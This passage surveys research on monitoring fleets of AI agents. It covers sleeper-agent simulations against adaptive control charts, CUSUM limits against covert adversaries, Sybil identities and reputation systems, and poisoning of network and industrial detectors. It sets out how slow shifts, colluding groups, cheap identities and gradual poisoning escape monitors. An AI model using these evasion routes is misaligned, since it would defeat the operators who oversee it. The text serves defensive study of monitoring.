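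Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can achieve both aims against every adversary, but this remains unproved. If a harmful shift and honest learning produced identical data, a monitor that received only those data would have to treat them alike. It is not known how much harm agents can do while their behaviour looks exactly like learning. The answer probably depends on what data the monitor receives. Helm and colleagues' monitor receives only answers to questions. They leave open whether access to tool calls, memory or written reasoning would help, though they expect the trade-off to remain.

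### Simulations with up to 100,000 agents

Helm and colleagues tested the adaptive chart with sleeper agents, which behave normally at first and later start answering some questions with a fixed marker phrase. Other agents may store the phrase and repeat it. When a single sleeper agent in the five-agent population turned quickly, the chart raised several alarms in a row. The honest agents became much less accurate but partly recovered. When the sleeper agent turned slowly, the chart's limits drifted along with the population, and the measurement mostly stayed within them. The honest agents' accuracy declined gradually and settled at a lower level.

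They then ran 100 simulations with no sleeper agent, 100 with a fast one and 100 with a slow one. The slow one set off fewer alarms than the fast one at all three thresholds (2, 3 and 5 standard deviations). At 5 standard deviations, its alarm rate was almost the same as with no sleeper agent.

The largest simulations had between 100 and 100,000 agents, with 30 runs for each setting and 30 matching runs without sleeper agents. The monitor questioned a panel of 100 agents, including at least one sleeper agent. In one setting, 100 sleeper agents turned slowly in a population of 100,000. Each agent had about 1,000 contacts, and there were 500 questions. By the end, 57% of the honest agents had the marker phrase in memory. The chart raised 0.65 times as many alarms as in the matching runs without sleeper agents. This shows no increase in alarms, but it doesn't justify concluding that sleeper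 agents suppress them.

This result also matters for monitors that compare agents with their peers. The sleeper agents were 0.1% of the population, far too few to move a median on their own. But the colluding group also includes agents that imitate them, and with more than half the population carrying the phrase, the group had passed the median's breakdown point. Limiting the number of malicious agents therefore limits the colluding fraction only if something also limits how far their behaviour spreads.

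With ten sleeper agents in a population of 100,000, the phrase reached 1% to 11% of the honest agents, depending on how many contacts each agent had. With 50 questions instead of 500, a single sleeper agent spread the phrase to every honest agent at every population size, but in populations of 1,000 or more the alarm rate rose by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8. An operator watching one population would struggle to notice this rise because each alarm would still look like the usual false alarms. The spread depended on the share of sleeper agents and the number of contacts, and hardly at all on population size itself.

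Two features of the simulations probably make the phrase spread more easily than misconduct would in a real fleet. The agents only look up and repeat stored answers, without planning, using tools or checking what they hear. In the 100-run comparison and all the larger simulations, a simple program also replaced the language model. When it found the marker phrase in memory, it repeated the phrase 80% of the time, a rate Helm and colleagues took from their runs with a real model. Holding a phrase in memory is also very different from adopting a harmful practice, which experiments with language-model agents test more directly.

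The simulations also make detection too easy because the sleeper agents neither coordinated with one another nor adjusted to the chart. An adversary who did both could be harder to detect.

### Adding up small deviations

A natural response to slow change is to let small deviations accumulate. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, does this by keeping a running total. Huberts, Goedhart and Does (2022), in *Improved control chart performance using cautious parameter learning*, give the upper total as

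$$C_t = \max\left(0,\; C_{t-1} + z_t - a\right)$$

where z is the current reading's distance above the baseline mean, in standard deviations, and a is an allowance that keeps ordinary variation from building up. The chart raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold, and a second total does the same for downward shifts. With an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5, a lasting shift of one standard deviation triggers an alarm after about ten readings. A Shewhart chart with limits at 3 takes about 44 on average. An exponentially weighted moving average, which gives recent readings more weight than old ones, has a similar advantage for small shifts.

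If the baseline is correct and fixed, a CUSUM also limits the harm from a patient adversary. The time to detect a shift of a given size grows only with the logarithm of γ, the average number of readings between false alarms. But Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026) prove in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* that an adversary who knows γ can choose a shift so small that detection takes about as long as a false alarm would.

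A shift this small does little damage per reading. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2025) measures total damage as the size of the shift multiplied by the average time to detection, and finds that it grows at most in proportion to √γ. The paper's formulas give a maximum of about 0.77√γ. If false alarms come once in 10,000 readings, that is 77 standard deviations in total, or about 150 extra files in the example fleet. The formulas assume a detector that knows the honest baseline exactly and is tuned to the size of the shift, so a less well-tuned detector would allow more damage.

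This limit disappears with an adaptive baseline. Helm and colleagues explain that a CUSUM measured against a sliding window absorbs a lasting shift just as a Shewhart chart does. Once shifted readings fill the window, new ones look normal and add nothing unusual to the total. The total retains only what accumulated while the shift was entering the window, which is little if the shift is slow enough. If the CUSUM uses a fixed baseline instead, changes from legitimate learning accumulate too, and the false alarms return.

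Both approaches appear in current work on language models. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses a CUSUM whose baseline comes only from healthy runs. That suits a stable task if someone can tell which runs were healthy. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026), a review, cites work by Helm and colleagues for the point that fixed baselines may be inadequate when agents learn or drift.

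### Running a fixed and an adaptive baseline together

An operator can also run both kinds of chart on the same measurement. Each catches something that the other misses.

| Lasting change in behaviour | Fixed baseline | Adaptive baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Large and sudden | Alarms that continue | Alarms that soon stop |
| Slow, but large in total | Alarms once enough change has built up | Few or no extra alarms |

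If only the fixed chart raises alarms, the population has probably drifted. An adaptive chart alone would miss this, so using both is an improvement. But the table doesn't distinguish honest from harmful change. A new model produces the same pattern as a sudden attack, and gradual learning produces the same pattern as gradual poisoning. An operator can use the two charts to see how fast behaviour changed, but a person or other evidence must establish why.

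Helm and colleagues suggest a different pair, an adaptive Shewhart chart and a CUSUM with a sliding window. Since the two miss different kinds of change, running both may leave an adversary fewer ways to evade detection. They have not tested this, and each chart would still absorb a slow enough shift into its baseline.

The fixed chart also needs a new baseline after every legitimate change that lasts. Otherwise its alarms will continue indefinitely, and operators will learn to ignore them. Using the pair of charts therefore does not settle when to replace the fixed baseline or who should decide.

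### Updating only when there is a recorded cause

One possible rule is to update the baseline when recent data look clean. Huberts and colleagues tested a cautious version, in which a chart delays each update until recent readings are close enough to the old baseline. They began with 50 clean readings and then shifted the process by half a standard deviation. With the settings earlier researchers had proposed, more than 60% of the Shewhart charts updated on shifted data before raising an alarm.

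This did not always make the charts worse. With only 50 clean readings, the first estimate was so rough that even slightly contaminated data improved it. With 500 or more, Huberts and colleagues found that updating often did harm, and they recommend not updating the baseline for shifts of up to one standard deviation. In their study, however, normal behavior never changed, so updating could help only by reducing estimation error. These results suggest that a new fleet needs a large clean sample from the start, but its baseline will still need updating when the work changes.

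A stricter rule requires a reason from outside the data. NHS England's *Making data count* (2019), a guide to control charts for health service staff, allows new limits only if the data show a statistically significant change, staff can identify a real change in the process that caused it, and the change has lasted for an appropriate number of readings. In the guide's dice example, recalculating the limits from just four readings gave several false signals when the process had not changed, while never recalculating them left a chart that was likely to hide any further change.

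For a fleet of agents, the recorded cause might be a new model, a new tool or a change of task. Behaviour that drifted without such an entry would still be compared with the old baseline, so even slow drift would become visible once the total was large enough. This blocks the automatic absorption that Helm and colleagues describe. However, the rule comes from hospitals, where nobody is trying to corrupt the chart. A colluding group can meet the requirement that a change must last simply by keeping up its behaviour. Protection against such a group depends on the recorded cause, so the monitored agents must not be able to write or edit the record of changes.

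A colluding group can also hide a shift in its behaviour by timing it to the week a new model arrives. The record then gives a reason for the change but doesn't show how much of it the new model caused. An operator can check this by running the new model on known tasks, isolated from the other agents, and comparing the shift in the test with the shift in the fleet. If the fleet shifted more, the difference would need another explanation.

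Ordinary learning is harder to handle because it often has no date and no single cause. If the operator accepts "the agents learned" as a reason, the rule protects no better than automatic updating. If the operator rejects it, every gradual improvement leads to an investigation. In a fleet that learns every day, the baseline could then adapt only as fast as staff can investigate.

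## Theory: what can be guaranteed when identities are cheap

A median-based monitor fails once the colluding group makes up half of the agents it counts. In robust statistics, the size of that group is taken as given, but a principal who can register new agents for almost nothing can choose that size. A defender therefore also has to limit how many identities one principal can bring into the baseline, or how much weight they carry.

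### Telling strangers apart

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that, without a trusted authority to vouch for identities, one party on an open network can always pose as several, except under assumptions about resources and coordination that are unrealistic in a large system. A computer on such a network receives only messages, signed with keys that anyone can generate, so it has no direct way to tell how many separate parties sent them.

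The only direct evidence that two identities belong to different parties is that together they can do something one party could not do alone. The computer might test this by sending each identity a puzzle that takes a lot of calculation to solve and almost none to check. It might instead give each a large file of random data to store, or accept only replies that arrive within a short time.

But these tests measure resources, so if the weakest honest participant can pass, a party with 50 times its resources can pass as 50 identities. The tests must also run on every identity at the same time. Otherwise a party can solve a puzzle under one name, then reuse the same machine for the next, and create unlimited identities. A storage test can prevent this reuse without simultaneous testing by requiring new excerpts of the file indefinitely, but then the file takes up most of every honest participant's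 disk.

Letting existing members vouch for newcomers creates further problems. If the system admits anyone vouched for by q accepted identities, a group that controls q such identities can admit as many fakes as it likes. Even a single party with minimal resources can cheat if the honest members don't coordinate their tests, because it can present a different identity to each separate set of q members. With 100 honest members and q = 5, it can obtain 20 identities.

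Douceur points out that if a system tolerates a fraction φ of bad identities, and each bad party can present g of them, the system tolerates only a fraction φ/g of bad parties. For the median, with φ = 50% and g = 10, that is 5%. The exact limit is higher, because the extra identities also increase the total. One bad principal with ten agents offsets ten honest principals with one agent each, so the median fails when one principal in eleven (about 9%) is bad.

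### What certification, fees and resource tests cost

Certification is the only remedy that could eliminate the Sybil attack. But *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no method for ensuring that each party gets only one certificate. In practice, someone has to check applicants manually or in person, which is expensive and can slow down a large system. The certifying authority must also find and revoke lost and stolen identities.

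A company that runs all its own agents is already such an authority, because it issues their credentials. This control over credentials keeps outsiders from registering agents, but a credential stays valid when an intruder captures the agent that holds it. If customers or suppliers bring their own agents, the company has to certify principals too.

Some systems rely on an authority without their designers realising it. Douceur gives the example of a storage network that derived identities from internet addresses, and so depended on whoever assigned the addresses. A proposed change to internet addressing would have removed much of the protection this provided, without any change to the storage network. Similarly, a monitor that treats each customer account as a separate principal is only as reliable as the checks at sign-up.

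Fees are easier to administer, but Traupman, in a 2007 paper on reputation systems, warns that a fee high enough to prevent bad behaviour may also discourage legitimate participants. Fees also deter an attacker only if they exceed the expected gain. At one dollar per agent, a hundred fake agents cost $100, far less than a customer database is worth. Resource tests have the same weakness, and they make every honest participant use computing power or storage to prove that it exists.

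### Why a score that treats everyone alike can be inflated

A system that can't keep fake identities out might still give them no advantage. Cheng and Friedman (2005) formalized this idea in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*. They represent a reputation system as a graph in which the number on a link from A to B is how much A trusts B. A reputation function computes a score for each participant from the graph. An attacker can create identities, link them to one another as strongly as it likes and divide its own links among them, but it can't create trust from honest participants.

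A function is value Sybil-proof if none of the attacker's identities can score higher than the attacker would have scored alone. It is rank Sybil-proof if none of them can match or outscore a participant who would otherwise have ranked above the attacker.

Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric function is Sybil-proof, except trivial ones such as a function that gives everybody the same score. A symmetric function uses only the pattern of links, so renaming the participants doesn't change their scores. PageRank, which Google's founders devised to rank web pages by the links between them, is symmetric in its basic form.

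A symmetric scoring function cannot be rank Sybil-proof, because an attacker can copy the whole network. The attacker creates one fake identity for every participant and reproduces all the links between participants. The graph then consists of two identical halves, so a symmetric function must give each participant and its copy the same score. The attacker owns the copy of the top-ranked participant and therefore shares first place.

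This trick doesn't work against a function that measures trust from a chosen starting point, because that point is in the original half, and no trust flows from there into the copy unless somebody honest trusts the attacker.

### Maximum flow in a small graph

The maximum flow from a starting point to a participant is the most trust that can pass between them when no link carries more than the amount assigned to it. Suppose an operator starts from S, an agent it has audited. S trusts A with 10 units and B with 6. A trusts C with 4 and the attacker, M, with 3. B trusts M with 2, and M trusts C with 2.

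M's score is 3 + 2 = 5, and C's is 4 + 2 = 6. M creates ten identities and connects itself and them to one another with links of 1,000 units each. Trust from S can still reach these eleven identities only through the links from A and B to M, which carry a total of 5 units.

| Participant | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 6 |
| M | 5 | 5 |
| Each of the ten fakes | – | 5 |
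| M and its fakes, separate scores added up | 5 | 55 |
| M and its fakes, supplied by a single flow | 5 | 5 |

Maximum flow is value Sybil-proof because no single identity gains anything, but the fakes have gained a great deal in total. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) point out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that Cheng and Friedman's definitions do not cover this total. If a monitor used the separate scores as weights in a baseline, M and its fakes would rise from 19% of the total weight to 71%. To prevent this, the monitor would have to send one flow to all agents at once, so that they share at most 5 of the 16 units that leave S.

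M can also gain by lowering C's score. It splits into two unconnected identities, one that keeps the incoming trust and one that holds the link to C. C's score then drops to 4, below M's 5. Stannat and colleagues describe maximum flow as rank Sybil-proof too, but that is true only if the attacker adds links and never withholds any. Scoring each participant by its single strongest path from S prevents this attack. C then scores 4 and M scores 3, and M can't reduce C's score because C's best path doesn't pass through M. However, B's trust in M no longer adds to M's score, and a second independent recommendation wouldn't add to an honest agent's score either.

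*MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) is designed to limit the attacker's total gain. It weakens trust with every step away from the starting point, and reduces the score of anyone whom trust reaches mainly through one intermediary. Both measures limited the gain in simulated attacks on the forum of MakerDAO, a finance project that its users govern, using about three years of activity from 2,057 participants. A third measure, which gave old feedback less weight, made things worse, because the attacker could add fresh identities every week and new feedback counted most. Adaptive baselines have a similar weakness, since they favour whoever produces the most recent data.

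Nasrulin and colleagues also conjecture, but have not proved, that no reputation system can do all three of the following: resist Sybil identities, work without trusted parties, and cover every kind of contribution. If they are right, the operator of a private fleet can most easily give up working without trusted parties, since it already has staff and systems that it trusts.

### SybilGuard and SybilLimit

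Maximum flow assigns scores to participants, while other methods use the same kind of graph to decide which identities to accept. SybilGuard (Yu, Kaminsky and Gibbons, 2006) is based on the principle that malicious users can create many identities but few trust relationships with honest people. As a result, few links, called attack edges, connect the honest region of the graph to the fake one.

SybilGuard uses random walks, which follow one randomly chosen link after another, to find this bottleneck. If 10,000 honest participants have ten links each, and ten attack edges connect them to the fake region, a walk inside the honest region has about a one in 10,000 chance of crossing into the fake region at each step.

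Each participant sends out a walk of roughly √n log n steps, where n is the number of honest participants, which is about 900 steps here. One participant accepts another if their walks cross. Two honest walks of this length almost always cross, for the same reason that two people in a fairly small crowd often share a birthday. About nine in ten of the walks never leave the honest region.

A fake identity's walk can reach the honest region only over an attack edge. SybilGuard fixes in advance which link a walk leaves each participant by, based on the link it arrived on. All walks that enter over the same attack edge therefore follow the same path from there, however many fakes send them. As a result, SybilGuard accepts at most on the order of √n log n fakes per attack edge.

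SybilLimit, a successor from 2008, replaces the long walk with many short ones of about log n steps and compares the links on which they end. If one short walk strays into the fake region, the others remain useful. The bound falls to the order of log n fakes per attack edge, which greatly reduces the share of fakes that could enter a baseline. Ignoring constants, ten attack edges in this network would let in about 9,200 fakes under SybilGuard's bound, or 48% of all accepted identities, compared with about 90, or 1%, under SybilLimit's.

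Both methods assume that the honest region is well connected, so that a fairly short walk can end up almost anywhere in it. If a company's accounting agents deal almost entirely with one another, they look just like a fake region, and either method may reject them all.

The assumption that attack edges are scarce is also doubtful for AI agents. The theory is based on human acquaintance, which takes time to build. If agents accept messages from anyone, a record of who talks to whom is useless as a trust graph. An intruder who captures an honest agent also gains its links. In the example network, capturing one agent would double the number of attack edges.

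### The inference for a population baseline

None of these theorems is about monitors that learn normal behaviour. Their relevance is an inference from the fact that a mean or median with one vote per agent is also symmetric, because it ignores who the agents are. Such a rule can't be used to determine which side is honest once half the agents collude, and an attacker can reach that fraction at will when identities are cheap.

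The remedies should carry over too. A monitor could give each principal one vote, however many agents it runs, or weight agents by the trust that flows to them from an audited starting point. Either would limit what an attacker gains by adding identities. But the first requires reliable records of who owns each agent, and the second requires a sound starting point and trust links that honest agents don't grant freely. Both methods need a trusted reference that the agents can't alter.

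Weighting also creates risks. In the small graph, A receives 10 of the 16 units that leave S, so an attacker would gain more by capturing A than by creating any number of fakes. New honest agents have little weight, and if their work differs from that of established agents, the monitor may flag them.

Weighting also does not stop imitation. In the simulations by Helm and colleagues, the honest agents that picked up the marker phrase would have kept their full weight because their identities were genuine.

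### Anduin

Agents that buy services from one another leave a record that could serve as a trust graph. Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Anduin* on x402, a protocol that lets a program pay for a web service as part of its request. Their data cover 66 million payments over 157 days, from about 163,000 buyers to 50,000 providers. The payments totaled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent. The researchers wanted to avoid deposits, puzzles and credentials because buyers and sellers would have to agree on these before trading.

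Anduin rates a provider separately for each buyer. It starts from the providers the buyer has already paid, finds their other customers, and looks at where else those customers spend money. Trust flows along this route, and the amounts paid limit how much can pass. An attacker can send any sum in a circle between its own accounts for little more than transaction fees, but to join the route it must pay a provider the buyer already uses. Ramji and colleagues prove that the attacker's rating can't exceed the total it has paid to such providers, however many identities it creates.

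The proof assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers the buyer already uses. It also assumes that no honest customer has paid the attacker's provider, on the grounds that such a payment would reflect genuine service. The guarantee therefore does not cover a provider that serves its customers well for a month and then turns to fraud.

Ramji and colleagues computed ratings from 90 days of payments and checked them against the next 30 days. The check covered 813 buyers, each of whom started using an established provider that was new to them in that period. They also calculated the least an attacker would have to spend to reach a given place on every one of these buyers' lists. Collaborative filtering, the standard method used for comparison, counts how many customers who share providers with the buyer have also paid the candidate.

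| Rating method | Buyers whose next new provider ranked first | Cost of first place on all 813 lists | Cost of a place in the top 25 on all lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Anduin, plain maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Anduin, amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Plain maximum flow often produces ties because the buyer's own spending caps every provider's rating. The amplified version raises that cap when several customers support the same candidate. It predicts buyers' choices about as well as collaborative filtering does, but buying first place costs 23 times as much. That cost, $8,259, is 20% of everything these 813 buyers had spent.

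The protection is weaker than that percentage suggests, because it comes to about $10 per buyer, and a place in the top 25 costs only 1.3% of the buyers' spending. Reaching first place for the biggest buyer, who had spent $12,612, would cost $291. The defence makes manipulation cost money, but the amount depends on how much honest buyers spend, which is unrelated to the damage a bad provider could do.

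Ramji and colleagues got their most accurate predictions by counting the days on which a customer had paid a provider, ignoring the amounts. They describe the need to wait a day as a real constraint on attackers, but a hundred identities can wait out the same day, so the delay does little to stop an attacker who has many.

### AgentValve

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) directly limits the money at risk. Each link has a capacity, the amount that one agent is prepared to risk on another. A payment goes through only if paths from buyer to provider have enough unused capacity, which the system then reserves. If the buyer reports good service, the reserved capacity becomes available again and the buyer gains a direct link to the provider. If the buyer reports bad service, that capacity is permanently lost.

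Every path from an honest buyer to a fraudulent provider crosses from the honest region into the fraudulent one. Zhang and colleagues prove that, at any one moment, honest agents can lose at most the total capacity of the links that cross, so new identities behind those links don't change the limit.

The guarantee depends on the assumption that a set of starting agents is honest. A new provider can buy an initial link from one of them for a non-refundable fee equal to the capacity it receives, so splitting the fee among a thousand identities buys no more total capacity than paying it for one.

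Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype on a graph of 1,055 agents and 1,628 links, derived from about six months of Ethereum transactions. They marked five regions as fraudulent and added up to 10,000 fake identities to each. The money at risk stayed at the limit however many fakes they added. Under two comparison rules, which added up positive feedback or the value of reported transactions, it grew in proportion to the number of fakes. The test confirms that the software matches the proof, but it doesn't show how scarce links to fraudulent agents would be in a working market, because the researchers chose the regions themselves.

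The protection also blocks a lot of honest trade. With the most generous settings tested, the system admitted only half of the sample payments on the Ethereum graph. The links had too little capacity for 44% of the sample payments, whatever the settings. The system admitted nearly 100% of payments on artificial graphs with many more links. Approving a common payment cost between 4 and 21 cents, far more than the median x402 payment of one cent.

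The limit applies at any one moment, but losses can add up over time. Good feedback creates new capacity, so a provider can earn trust before abusing it. If a buyer doesn't recognise a fraud before the deadline for feedback, the system restores the capacity and the same fraud can happen again. Slow poisoning of an adaptive baseline works similarly.

### What a payment can vouch for

A payment to an independent provider shows that somebody gave up money, so a long history of such payments is expensive to fake. Repeated payments also suggest that the buyer was satisfied, if the buyer could tell good service from bad.

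But payments don't show that two buyers are independent, since one principal can pay from ten accounts. They can also hide differences between agents, because several agents may share one account. A new agent has no history, and a captured agent keeps the good history it built before it was captured.

For a behavioural monitor, the most important gap in payment histories is that they don't show how an agent did its work. An agent may pay its suppliers reliably while copying customer records. Payment histories could help the operator decide how much weight to give an agent in a baseline, but the monitor would still need other evidence that the agent's behaviour is sound. Many agents inside a company never pay anyone, so the operator would need another basis for their weights as well as evidence about their behaviour.

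## Experiments on poisoned detectors in networks and federated learning

Before operators had fleets of AI agents to monitor, security researchers tried to corrupt detectors that learn normal behaviour from the systems they guard. They ran tests on internet traffic, computers that estimate their distance from one another, a small water-treatment plant, and machine-learning models that many parties train together. These tests show how the detectors fail in conditions that the theorems simplify or leave out.

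### A traffic detector that learned from poisoned traffic

An internet provider may hardly notice when an attacker floods a victim with traffic, because the flood is small compared with the other traffic on its links. One well-known detector looks for such floods with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which traffic across all the links varies most. The detector treats these directions as normal and raises an alarm when too much of the current traffic lies outside them.

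*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) tested this detector on records from Abilene, a US research network with 12 hubs. The researchers trained it on one week of traffic and then simulated floods in the following week, one for each of 144 routes in each five-minute interval. Throughout the training week, the attacker added junk traffic to the route that would later be flooded. This made traffic on the route more variable, which tilted the directions the detector treated as normal towards that route, so the later flood resembled ordinary variation. PCA learns excess variance as part of the norm, whereas the filtering method from robust statistics treats it as a sign of corruption.

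*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) reported results for an attacker who could see the traffic at only one hub. The 2009 paper added an attacker who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic.

| Attacker's knowledge | Average extra traffic | Share of floods missed |
|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | none | 4% |
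| Traffic at one hub | 4% | 8% |
| Traffic at one hub | 10% | 24% |
| All traffic, present and future | 10% | 38% |
| All traffic, present and future | 30% | about 90% |

The all-knowing attacker is unrealistic, and Rubinstein and colleagues included it to find the limits of the method. They also thought an operator would probably notice 30% extra traffic.

An attacker who spread the poisoning over several weeks needed much less traffic. Each week the detector removed the traffic it had flagged and retrained on the rest, but the junk traffic it had accepted made it more tolerant the next week. In the 2008 results, the detector missed half the floods after three weeks. The 2009 paper tested gradual poisoning on simulated traffic because the real traffic changed so much that the detector performed inconsistently from week to week even without an attacker.

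Letting the detector use more directions did not help. ANTIDOTE instead uses the directions in which the traffic's median absolute deviation (MAD) is largest, with a median as the centre. It also needed a new alarm threshold, because the old one was based on the assumption that leftover traffic follows a bell curve and would have flagged far too much normal traffic with the robust directions. The new threshold comes from a curve with heavier tails, fitted using the median and the MAD.

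ANTIDOTE and the original detector performed about equally well on clean data. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) reports that when an attacker added 10% extra traffic at one hub, the original detector degraded badly but ANTIDOTE was only slightly affected. The original was also especially weak on two routes between Chicago and Los Angeles, where it detected changes poorly even when trained on clean data. ANTIDOTE largely removed that weakness.

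These results support using robust estimates in a working detector, but the experiments did not test how large a colluding group ANTIDOTE could withstand. One attacker poisoned one route at a time, and all other traffic was legitimate.

### Frog-boiling

Network coordinate systems are a closer parallel to a fleet of agents. File-sharing programs use these systems to find nearby computers without measuring the delay to every one. Each computer has a position on an imaginary map, and the distance between two positions predicts the delay between the computers. To keep its position accurate, a computer regularly contacts others, compares the measured delay with the distance on the map, and shifts its position slightly toward or away from theirs. But it relies on the positions the others report, so a computer that reports a false position can make it shift to the wrong place.

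One defence compares each report a computer receives with recent reports from all the peers it has contacted, and with a longer history. The computer ignores reports that differ too much. Accepted reports become part of the next comparison, so this filter is an adaptive population baseline.

*The Frog-Boiling Attack* (Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues, 2009) tested the filter on about 400 computers in PlanetLab, an international research network. The attackers lied consistently and in small steps, each of which the filter accepted. The attack is named after the folk tale of a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating up.

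Without attackers, the typical delay prediction was off by 12%. When attackers made up 11% of the network, the error reached 25% about six hours after they joined. The same share of attackers reporting random positions caused an error of 23% in a network with no filter, so the filter gave no net protection once attackers adapted to it. Even with 5% attackers, the error exceeded 50% after nearly 15 hours.

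Honest computers helped spread the shift by truthfully reporting their new positions to others. In one test, attackers made up 6% of the network and pulled 37% of it one way and the other 57% the opposite way, so the two parts drifted steadily apart. The displacement bounds for adaptive baselines would not hold here, because the honest computers moved too.

The filter prevented very large steps from working, which limited how fast the norm could move but not how far. A stricter filter might have done better. Chan-Tin and colleagues used a looser setting than the filter's designers had, because they found that delays on PlanetLab varied so much that the original setting rejected many honest reports.

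### Trusted computers and witnesses

*The Frog-Boiling Attack*, an extended version of the study by Chan-Tin, Heorhiadi and colleagues, tested two stronger defences. One relied on trusted computers, 8% of the network, that communicated only with each other to work out everyone's filter settings. In simulations with 20% attackers, the network still split in two, and computers ended up 2.2 times as far from the centre of the other half as from the centre of their own. In an undivided network, that ratio is about 1.

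The typical prediction error stayed the same throughout, so an operator who watched only the average error would have thought the network was healthy. The filter flagged very few of the false reports.

The failure of this defence is consistent with the theorems in which a small trusted sample identifies the honest norm, because the trusted computers were used differently here. They supplied the filter's settings, while each ordinary computer still evaluated new reports partly by its own past errors, which the attackers could influence. A trusted reference protects a baseline only if the monitor compares behaviour directly with that reference.

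The other defence, a reputation system called Veracity, had seven witness computers measure their delay to any computer that reported a new position. At least four of them had to find the report accurate within a set tolerance. A second check, on seven randomly chosen computers, rejected any update that would noticeably worsen predictions. With 15% attackers on PlanetLab, the network split until the ratio reached 3. Every false report passed both checks, probably because the witnesses' own positions had shifted, so their measurements were no longer an independent test.

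Later defences for these systems relied less on learned behaviour. Some check for violations of rules that hold for any set of correctly working computers, whatever positions they have recently reported.

### An industrial detector that resisted, then failed

Madani and Vlajic (2018) found in *Robustness of Deep Autoencoder in Intrusion Detection under Adversarial Contamination* that contaminated training data harmed an autoencoder less than it harmed a detector based on principal components. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses data and then tries to reconstruct it. After training on normal readings, it reconstructs similar readings well and unusual ones badly, so a large reconstruction error can trigger an alarm.

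Two later studies tested poisoning attacks on autoencoders that monitored a scaled-down water-treatment plant in Singapore. The attacker knew everything about the detector and falsified one sensor's readings. The detector retrained on any new readings that had raised no alarm. The attacker wanted it to later accept a particular false reading, such as a low water level in a full tank, which would cause the tank to overflow.

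In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tried to use poisoning to hide ten attacks recorded at the plant, and failed with all ten at full size. When they scaled the attacks down, four got past the detector, one of them without any poisoning. Adding two related signals to the model stopped three of the four, and halving the alarm threshold stopped the other. Kravchik and Shabtai concluded that such detectors are not easy to manipulate.

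The follow-up, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021), reached a different result, though several conditions had changed. It tested seven of the same attacks on models with input windows of 2 to 30 consecutive readings. The simpler of its two poisoning methods succeeded in 25 of 28 combinations of attack and window length.

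| Condition | 2020 study | 2021 study |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Ten, as recorded at the plant | Seven, recreated by altering normal recordings |
| Size of the false readings | Often far outside the normal range | Changes no larger than the width of the normal range |
| Signals in the model | Two, later four for some attacks | Three or four |
| Consecutive readings in a window | 2 | 2 to 30 |
| Alarm threshold | 0.2, or 0.1 for one attack | 0.2, or 0.1 for three attacks |

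The way the researchers built the attacks probably explains much of the difference. On a scale where normal readings ran from 0 to 1, the false water level in one recorded attack was 1.8, and false flow-meter readings were much further outside the normal range. In the follow-up, the researchers could not recover the true readings behind the recorded attacks, so they applied similar changes to normal data. They also left out the flow-meter attacks. The resulting false readings were closer to what the detector already accepted. But neither study changed the conditions one at a time, so the cause remains uncertain.

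More signals and longer windows should make poisoning harder, so they don't explain the attackers' success. For two of the attacks, the follow-up used the same four signals that had stopped poisoning in 2020, yet the poisoning worked. Adding related signals is therefore not a dependable defence on its own.

Kravchik and colleagues also ran tests on artificial signals. Given unlimited time, they could make the detector accept almost any false reading within its output range. However, large changes often required several times as much poisoned data as the original training set contained. At a real plant, natural changes in the process might undo such a long attack, or an engineer might notice it.

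They tested three countermeasures:

- A lower alarm threshold made poisoning harder and sometimes impossible. On the plant's data, the threshold could drop from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms.
- Longer windows usually forced the attacker to supply more poisoned data. They reduced the detector's F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, only from 0.846 to between 0.824 and 0.831.
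- Two detectors with different window lengths protected each other. For one artificial attack, the attacker needed 8 poisoned samples against the short-window detector, 5 against the long-window one and 62 against both together.

The last result gives some support to running two differently built monitors on the same fleet. But both autoencoders kept learning from recent data, and the attacker eventually defeated the pair.

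### Comparing clients with each other or with clean data

In federated learning, many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train one model without sharing their data. Each client sends a central server an update, which is a list of proposed changes to the model, and the server averages the updates. Much like an agent monitor, the server has to decide which contributions are honest without seeing how the clients produced them.

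FoolsGold, which Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh proposed in 2018, looks for clients that are too alike. The server adds up all the updates that client i has sent so far to get its history, h. It then gives the client a weight that is roughly proportional to

$$1 - \max_{j \neq i} \cos(h_i, h_j)$$

FoolsGold compares clients' update histories by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two histories point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Clients with identical histories all get a weight of zero, however many there are. FoolsGold also corrects for honest clients that happen to resemble a colluding one. It needs no honest majority, and it withstood a test in which 99% of the clients were Sybil identities carrying out the same attack.

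However, a lone attacker keeps its full weight because it resembles no other client. The rule also relies on honest clients having different data, which may not be true of agents that are copies of one model.

FLTrust, which Cao, Fang and colleagues published in 2021, uses a trusted reference instead. The server keeps a small clean dataset and calculates its own update, g₀, from it. A client with update g gets the score

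$$\max(0, \cos(g, g_0))$$

The server ignores any update that points away from its own update, g₀. It rescales the others to the length of g₀, so that no client gains influence by sending a larger update, and averages them, weighted by their scores. With fewer than 100 clean examples, FLTrust trained models about as accurate as those trained without an attack, even when 40% to 60% of clients were malicious and adapted their attacks to the rule.

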